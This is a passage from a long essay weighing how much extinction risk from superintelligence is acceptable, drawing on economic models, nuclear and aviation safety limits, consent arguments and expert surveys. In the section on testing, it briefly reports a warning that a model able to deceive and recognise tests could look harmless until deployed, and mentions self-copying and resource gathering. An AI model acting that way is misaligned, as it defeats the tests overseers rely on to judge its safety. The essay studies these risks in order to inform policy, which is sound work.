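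In all these cases, people have to launch now or never. Launching at a risk of 90 per cent makes sense only if they can't have the same benefits later at a lower risk. Suppose that they can wait and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Jones's 91 per cent limit, taken at a curvature of 2, then falls to about 4.5 per cent, and the 90 per cent limit in the extinction example falls below 1 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, a longtermist in Jones's case should wait about 23 years. The option to wait also lowers the limits for people who discount more. At a curvature of 2, with 10 per cent growth and half the deaths, their limit falls from 29 per cent to about 5 per cent.

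Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that delaying AI may be best while its risk can still fall, and that his calculations apply once the risk can fall no further. His longtermist result is therefore much less radical than it appears.

### Is a pause worth the lost growth?

Houlden explicitly adds waiting to the model. In one version, AI brings 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause increases total well-being only when the curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 per cent. Otherwise, people lose more from delayed growth than they gain in safety. In the best case, the pause makes the future 3.27 per cent more valuable.

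Houlden also let people choose the length of the pause. If the yearly risk falls by about 10 per cent for each year of pausing, a five-year pause lowers it from 1 to 0.6 per cent and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 per cent. In the original results, pauses like these were the best choice only when safety improved quickly and people either kept gaining a lot from extra wealth or discounted the future very little. With greater curvature, the best choice was not to pause.

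In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. The code looked for a pause length that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones, so it could miss a very different length that was better still. This can happen when a short pause does harm but a long one does good. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, so the original results are poor evidence that people who gain little from extra wealth should go ahead without pausing. In Jones's second model, such people have good reason to wait. At a curvature of 2, with no effect on deaths and safety improving by a tenth each year, the launch limit falls from 4.9 per cent to 1.6 per cent or less.

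In 2026, Gan calculated what the customers of AI companies would lose from a delay. In the same scenario of an eighteen-month race to highly capable AI, a company first spends all its computing power on safety research, then carries out the development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts development a year late, it can proceed at the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and it uses the rest for more safety research.

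Gan calculates how productive safety research must be for this plan to keep the monthly risk under a fixed cap while delaying development by no more than a year. At that minimum, the plan cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, they lose only 4.1 per cent under a version with seven and a half months of safety work. Gan doesn't convert lives and services into a common unit, but Jones's figures suggest that the reduction in risk is worth far more than the lost services, and that 8 per cent is still too high for people with a curvature of 2 or more, unless AI lengthens their lives.

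Most of these models treat a world without new technology as perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that some dangerous technologies may already exist. If so, progress could reduce the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to want to pay more for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may well be high. This is a good argument against stopping technology in general, but a weaker one against delaying superintelligence, since people could go on developing vaccines and other protective technologies in the meantime.

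### How much should people spend on safety?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

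His main example starts with a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only people alive today. If they also care about one future generation as large as their own, they should spend 29.5 per cent.

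Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model ten million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, spending would not be worthwhile if the starting risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). Jones told Gilson, who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

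That conclusion seems sound, but the larger figures depend on Jones's guesses about how much safety the money could buy. The 15.8 per cent in the main example would be nearly $5 trillion a year, and it is hard to see how alignment research could use so much, at least at first. Jones suggests taxing AI chips as one way to pay for more safety research.

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even higher figures. They imagine that AI runs the economy, which grows by 30 per cent a year, and ask how much people would give up to be certain that the AI is aligned with their interests. With log utility and a discount rate of 3 per cent, people would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption for ever to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, and 92 per cent to prevent certain extinction in a hundred years. Even when the risks are 1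 per cent at the start and another 1 per cent fifty years later, they would give up at least a tenth of their consumption in every case the paper considers.

These sacrifices are less extreme than they sound. People who gave up 87.5 per cent of their consumption would start with an eighth of what they have now, but at 30 per cent growth they would be back to today's level in about seven years and would keep getting richer. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what share of their income people should spend today, when incomes grow much more slowly. Growiec and Prettner have better support for their claim that the world spends far too little. They cite an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while spending billions on making AI more capable.

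### Why do the limits differ a hundredfold?

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much launch risk a government should accept. In their main case, with a curvature of 1.5, the limit is 0.28 per cent, which would satisfy the looser versions of the near-certainty standard. (One passage mistakenly gives 0.0028 per cent.) The case assumes a 3 per cent discount rate, growth of 30 per cent with AI and 1.75 per cent without it, and a one-time risk of extinction when AI takes over. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, people should accept it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept growing with the economy, they should never accept it.

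Jones's limit with nearly log utility is 35 per cent, more than a hundred times as high as Growiec and Prettner's, although he assumes much slower growth. When Growiec and Prettner switch to log utility and change nothing else, their limit rises to 45 per cent. They conclude that the limit is extremely sensitive to the curvature of the utility function, and they prefer a curvature above 1 because most studies of people's behaviour find values in that range.

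But curvature matters so much in their model mainly because of how they value life today. Jones chooses his numbers so that a year of life is always worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption against a minimum at which life has no value, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, the minimum would be one dollar a year. At a curvature of 1.5, people would already have 99.5 per cent of the well-being that unlimited wealth could give them. A year of life would be worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $17 million for Jones's average American, compared with $250,000 in Jones's own model.

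The next table separates the two effects. Every figure uses Growiec and Prettner's assumptions about growth and discounting. The middle column uses Jones's valuation of a year of life, and the last column gives Growiec and Prettner's own results.

| Curvature | Limit if a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption | Growiec and Prettner's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0.28% |
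| 2 | 7.8% | 0.001% |

With Jones's value of life, raising the curvature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the limit by less than a factor of four. Replacing his value with Growiec and Prettner's then lowers it by a factor of nearly sixty. Jones bases his figure on the values regulators use when they weigh lives against money, but the evidence on curvature does not support a value of $17 million for one year of life. The 0.28 per cent limit is therefore probably much too strict for the choice Growiec and Prettner describe, in which people must take AI now or do without it. If people can wait instead, and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the 16 per cent limit falls to about 4.5 per cent.

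## Can a strict standard be defended without longtermism?

No regulator would license a power station with a 4.5 per cent chance of killing everyone living nearby, and the refusal would not depend on concern for the far future. Safety rules protect people who are alive now. If they were applied to superintelligence, they would set limits on risk far below most of those in the economists' models. Government cost-benefit analysis and the principle of consent also give reasons for caution that don't depend on future generations, although they support different standards.

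### What would a safety regulator allow?

*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance to its inspectors, sets the maximum risk of death at 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. Below 1 in a million a year, inspectors stop pressing for improvements. Between these levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A plant with a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year could run, but its owner would have to fit a better valve if the extra safety was worth the cost. British regulation therefore combines a fixed limit with something like a stopping rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may abandon a similar combination. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that the agency wants to remove the words "as low as reasonably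 achievable" from its radiation rules but keep the exposure limits.

The NRC also compares nuclear power with the other dangers people face. Its main goal, which NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces to 1986, is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. An American's yearly risk of accidental death is roughly 1 in 2,000, so the goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC's benchmark for the reactor itself is less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

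The best-known safety limit for aircraft is one in a billion. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), this is the maximum allowed chance, per hour of flight, of a failure that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, not to crashes overall. The International Federation of Airworthiness assumes that a large aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so the combined limit is one such accident in 10 million hours. At that rate, a ten-hour flight would carry a risk of one in a million.

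Regulators can be strict even when they can't calculate a probability. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts emergency-exit equipment from the agency's usual probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out the odds. The agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

All these limits apply to accidents that would kill only some people, and regulators often want larger accidents to be rarer. ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than its limit for one person's risk. If the permitted risk continues to fall in proportion as the number killed rises, an accident that would kill 8 billion people must be 80 million times rarer than one that would kill 100, so the limit for extinction is about 1 in 8 trillion a year.

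In 1980, an NRC advisory committee proposed an even steeper scale, which would have raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 100 deaths in one accident counted as 251. Starting from ONR's limit, that scale would lower the permitted risk of extinction to about 1 in 300 trillion a year. The NRC did not include any such weighting in its final goals.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, suggests a less extreme figure. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his testimony of December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Russell thought that people would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, comparable to the risk from asteroids. (Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets, one in a million per century, works out at the same yearly figure.)

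| Rule | Highest yearly risk of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| ONR's limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| ONR's limit for 100 or more deaths, taken literally | 1 in 100,000 |
| NRC's goal for people living near reactors | About 1 in 2 million |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million |
| ONR's limit for 100 deaths, scaled to 8 billion | About 1 in 8 trillion |

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be one in 100 million to one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits an extinction risk of about 0.1 per cent a year. His figure for a meltdown is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage. But he sets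 the acceptable chance of extinction only 10 to 100 times lower than that of a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more people.

The strictest limit in the table is 800 million times lower than the loosest, and almost all of that difference comes from scaling. British regulators are not nearly as strict in practice. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards such as chemical plants, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk, the danger of many deaths at once.

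But superintelligence would fail the ordinary limits without any scaling. If a launch has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, each person has at least a 1 per cent chance of dying from it, which is a hundred times ONR's annual limit. ONR doesn't accept averaging a brief risk over a long period as a sufficient defence, so it wouldn't be enough for a developer to say that the launch happens only once and that 1 per cent spread over the next 10,000 years is one in a million a year. ONR also tells inspectors to be wary of operators who justify a dangerous period by saying it will be short and then keep extending it.

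### What if there is no safe alternative?

Society loses relatively little by refusing to license a dangerous reactor, because people can get electricity in other ways. The NRC's goals include a comparison with "viable competing technologies". In 1980 its advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated, and proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output from a nuclear plant. In medicine, there may be no such substitute for superintelligence, which supports Bostrom's comparison with surgery.

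A strict limit could therefore do great harm if safety improves slowly. Starting from a launch risk of 20 per cent, research that removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year would take 160 years to bring it down to one in 100 million, by which time everyone alive today would be dead. If AI sped up the research so that it removed 90 per cent of the remaining risk each year, reaching the same limit would take a little over seven years.

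Nuclear regulators allow extra risk when leaving things alone is dangerous. Workers who dismantle an old plant may have to break into its containment, which temporarily raises the risk. ONR permits such work if the operator has weighed short-term risk against long-term risk and has suitable controls in place. People who favour an early launch can argue that humanity is in a similar position, with disease and other dangers in place of the decaying plant. However, ONR also expects operators to consider how they would reverse the work or recover control if something went wrong, and both might be impossible after the launch of a misaligned superintelligence.

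Aviation became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* puts the present rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about a hundred, and early passengers took risks that no regulator would allow today. This history is a reason to let people use weaker AI systems before the rules are perfect, but not to tolerate a risk of extinction, because no one would survive to learn from the mistake.

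### How much safety does cost-benefit analysis justify?

American regulators base the value they put on a life, which Jones took as about $10 million, on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $11.8 million to save one life on average. That was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

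Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that such figures justify far more spending to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations count for nothing. Using Ord's estimates, they put an American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade at about 1 per cent. They propose precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and that they think would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

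They then choose the assumptions least favourable to the package. An American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is still worth $646 billion. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 percentage points, their main figure for the value of a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

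For extinction, the calculation is the one Jones makes for one American, scaled up to the whole country. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves an average of 3.3 million lives in a population of 330 million. At $11.8 million a life, that is worth nearly $39 trillion. Even at $7 million a life, with ten years' discounting at 7 per cent, it is worth almost $12 trillion.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of Shulman and Thornley's package. On the same cautious assumptions, that money would be well spent if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 120,000. This is a strong argument for spending more, because it holds even if the estimates are far off. The $39 trillion figure is less reliable. It applies a value based on small risks to a much larger one, and it works out to $118,000 per American for a one-percentage-point reduction, which not everyone could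 pay.

A delay has to pass the same test, and it may cost much more than $10 billion. A year's delay that cost Americans $3 trillion in lost income would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.08 percentage points. Deaths during the delay could matter more. About 3 million Americans die each year, and if superintelligence would have saved all of them, their lives are worth about $35 trillion at the same value per life. The delay would then have to lower the risk by about 0.9 percentage points.

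If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, a government that counted deaths during the delay but ignored lost income should launch when the risk falls to about 8 per cent. If superintelligence would save only one in ten of the people who die, the limit would be 0.9 per cent. So standard cost-benefit analysis supports the near-certainty standard only when safety improves quickly or when waiting causes few deaths.

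Shulman and Thornley think it is an advantage that their approach requires less sacrifice than longtermism. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for this, and regulate so cautiously that it denied people new cures. Voters would not accept these policies. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. This is plausible for spending, where the cheapest precautions may provide most of the safety, but less so for delay. With the same rate of safety progress and a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a longtermist would wait until launch risk fell to 1 per cent rather than 8.

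### May a few companies gamble with everyone's lives?

Some people object to the gamble even if it would benefit the average person. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Altman could do far more good than the driver, but he was endangering 8 billion people, didn't know the odds and had hardly asked anyone.

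Häggström would accept a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that a new model ends civilisation, since crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of starting a global catastrophe. He finds a one in a million chance harder to accept, because it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He gives that number serious weight but, because of the problem of fanaticism, doesn't treat it as decisive. He considers longtermism an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030.

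The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". He put his own at 2 per cent, reasoning that other dangers also threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Häggström does not give his own number, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. At 2 per cent a release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors without catastrophe, but this is weak evidence of safety, because humanity would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten releases even if each carried a 2 per cent risk.

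Consent can't work for a whole society as it does in medicine. If every person had a veto, one objector could stop any large project, and Häggström concedes that technological progress would halt. But without a veto, some people will face the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

Britain took a step in this direction with nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

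People impose small risks on one another without asking, as drivers do on pedestrians, but most people benefit from road transport and many drive themselves. An AI company's gamble is much more one-sided, because a few people choose it and nobody else can opt out. In Fortune (2026), Russell says he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Häggström answers this kind of defence by saying that explaining a behaviour doesn't excuse it. Both men would make developers prove that their systems are safe, and Russell told the US Senate that developers should have to give regulators a rigorous proof.

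The argument from consent is a good way to show who should decide how much risk to accept, but it doesn't set a limit on that risk. If a well-informed public voted to accept a 5 per cent launch risk, the companies would have the public's consent, although those who voted against it would still face the danger.

### The bomb and the collider

Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it wouldn't, and three of them studied the question further. They concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its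 own, called for more research, and released it. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, since their report is dated 1946, a year after the test.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly set a limit in advance. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that there was never any such probability, because ignition was impossible. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, so the figure is poor evidence of what the project's leaders would have tolerated. If Compton did set this limit, it was more than 3,000 times stricter than 1 per cent, and he set it during a war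 in which he feared Germany would get the bomb first.

Physicists argued about a similar danger around 2000, when a new particle collider was about to open at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. One team used astronomical evidence to show that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 50 million, and found this reassuring.

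The physicist Adrian Kent replied in 2004 that such a limit still allowed an average of 120 deaths, with 6 billion people alive. Another team's most cautious limit allowed 60,000. Kent calculated that the risk would have to be below about one in a thousand trillion a year to be consistent with existing policy on radiation, even if future generations counted for nothing. Scaling the level at which ONR's inspectors stop asking for improvements from 100 deaths to 8 billion gives nearly the same limit.

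Kent was criticising the claim that the astronomical limits were reassuring enough by themselves. Those limits showed how large the risk could be without contradicting the evidence, and physicists also had theoretical reasons to think that it was zero. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. But Kent's limit on acceptable risk was much easier to accept for a collider, since delaying a particle physics experiment causes hardly any deaths.

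### Can precaution forbid every option?

People who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either. A patient with two years to live has no more control over a ten-year moratorium than anyone else has over a launch. Defenders of delay can reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them. This distinction is reasonable, but a government that bans superintelligence also stops others from trying to save them.

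Drug regulation offers a partial defence of such a ban. Regulators keep untested medicines off the market, and some patients die who might have lived. Some countries let dying patients try unapproved drugs because they are mainly risking their own lives, but the risks of launching a superintelligence could not be limited to volunteers.

The precautionary principle is another way to justify waiting. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters prove that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong versions forbid everything, including precautions, because every choice carries some danger. Nobody can prove that either launching or banning superintelligence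 is safe, since a launch might kill everyone and a ban might leave humanity exposed to a pandemic that superintelligence would have prevented.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this problem by limiting the principle to certain cases. He would have people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they can't estimate the probabilities reliably, care little about what they might gain beyond that outcome, and face an unacceptable disaster under the alternatives. Superintelligence clearly meets the last condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the person. Someone young, healthy and content might care little about living for centuries, but superintelligence might keep a dying person alive.

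## How well can the odds be known?

Gardiner would apply the precautionary principle only where people can't estimate the probabilities reliably. People who prefer a numerical limit need good estimates, because a limit of 1 per cent or one in a million is useful only if somebody can show that a system meets it.

### What can testing show?

An obvious way to measure a failure rate is to run a system many times and count the failures. But a system that has never failed may still fail tomorrow. If it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. This leaves an upper bound on the failure rate of about

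3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they need three million trials without a failure. If one of those trials failed, they could show only that the rate is below about 1.6 in a million. Confirming that an AI meets Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would take 300 million years of safe operation. Running 300 million copies for a year would not be a substitute, because copies of the same AI share faults, so their trials aren't independent.

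The trials also have to resemble real use. A valve maker can reproduce the pressure inside a reactor, but nobody can safely reproduce the launch of a superintelligence, when it would have real power and might be able to keep it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive people and recognise a test could seem harmless until it is in use.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous but would behave perfectly in every test, and that it is otherwise safe. It would pass three million tests in either case, so passing them leaves the chance of danger at 10 per cent. If the tests had an even chance of exposing a dangerous system, passing them would lower the chance of danger only to 5.3 per cent. Developers therefore need an argument for why the system is safe, as well as a record of good behaviour.

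### Could the safety argument be wrong?

Such an argument can also fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer calculates a launch risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument behind this figure contains a serious error, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the developer's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion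 would barely change the overall risk.

A 1 per cent chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on getting it right.

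An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. AI researchers have no established theory of superintelligence, so they are most exposed to errors like Kelvin's.

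Even careful arguments in physics have had gaps. The calculation that put the danger from the Brookhaven collider below 1 in 500 million a year took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. The collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed that the argument relied too heavily on the Earth's survival so far. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however rare such planets are. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion a year. Because a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is wrong, the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument fails.

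The objection that a mistake could just as easily mean the risk is lower than calculated holds for moderate estimates, but not for very low ones. If a developer puts launch risk at 20 per cent, a small chance of error hardly changes the estimate and might move it either way. An estimate of one in a million can hardly fall, but it can rise a great deal. Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument might be flawed too. Even so, someone who gave it only a 10 per cent chance of being right should raise an estimate of one in a million to about one in 10,000.

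A developer needs more confidence in the argument when the limit on risk is stricter. If launch risk is 10 per cent when the argument fails, a developer could meet a limit of 1 per cent with an argument that had a 9 per cent chance of being wrong. If launch risk is instead 50 per cent, the chance of error would have to be below 2 per cent. These requirements are demanding, but people can sometimes meet them. With a launch risk of 10 per cent, a limit of one in a million would require a chance of error below one in 100,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify such confidence in a single argument about a new kind of mind.

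Several independent arguments can give more assurance than one. Physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole argued that any such hole would evaporate. If it didn't, they added, it would probably keep an electric charge, and collisions in nature would then be a good guide to its effects. They also argued that stars would not have lasted so long if stable, neutral holes could grow quickly. In the developer's case, two independent arguments with a 1 per cent chance of error each would both fail only once in 10,000 times, bringing the overall risk down to about one in 100,000. A third would bring it close to one in a million. But arguments about AI are likely to share assumptions, such as that researchers can tell what a system is trying to do. If there is a 0.2 per cent chance that such an assumption is false and defeats all three arguments, the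 risk goes back up to about one in 5,000.

### What do researchers and forecasters estimate?

Nobody has yet produced a calculation of launch risk that most experts accept, so people rely on judgement. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes a survey the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, heard back from about 10 per cent and analysed 1,580 replies. It asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

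A quarter of researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put them at 25 per cent or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes from this that the field can't agree on anything. The sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it was drawn from. The answers also depend heavily on how questions are worded. Researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for machines that could do every job. Since a job is made up of tasks, the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and estimates of catastrophe may be just as sensitive to wording.

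More recent figures come from the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose 339 experts make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the survey, and the table gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

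| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Of the two scenarios, the rapid one is closer to a launch of superintelligence, but its 10 per cent figure doesn't measure the risk of a launch. The figure would include a disaster that killed a billion people even if humanity recovered, and would exclude a permanent AI takeover that killed hardly anyone.

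A third study used an even broader definition of catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, MIT researchers questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three anonymous rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The researchers defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the highest estimate was a 21.5 per cent chance of such harm by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities. This figure can't be compared with the other two, because an AI error that cost banks more than $100 billion but killed nobody would count as a catastrophe.

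Debate doesn't necessarily produce agreement either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed it at length. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Someone who finds the two groups equally credible should average the figures and get about 10 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, they would have to be more than 95 per cent confident that the sceptics are right. Expert judgement is therefore unlikely to satisfy even the loosest version of the near-certainty standard while a credible minority remains so worried.

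People close to the technology are no more precise. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton calls 10 per cent a not unreasonable estimate but says nobody knows how to calculate the odds.

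### How good have AI forecasts been?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, predicting that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 per cent by September.

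The researchers in the AI Impacts survey made a larger mistake. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a panel that considered a similar question in 2025. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

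Forecasts for a single year have been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 82 per cent against a forecast of 62. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

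Experts think the danger of catastrophe is about five times as high if AI progresses rapidly, so, given this record, people who expected slow progress should probably raise their estimates. Someone who gave the rapid scenario in the table a 20 per cent chance and the slow one 80 per cent would put the risk by 2100 at 3.6 per cent. Reversing those weights would raise it to 8.4 per cent. The record is also a reason to give less weight to superforecasters who think extinction is very unlikely because they expect AI to improve slowly.
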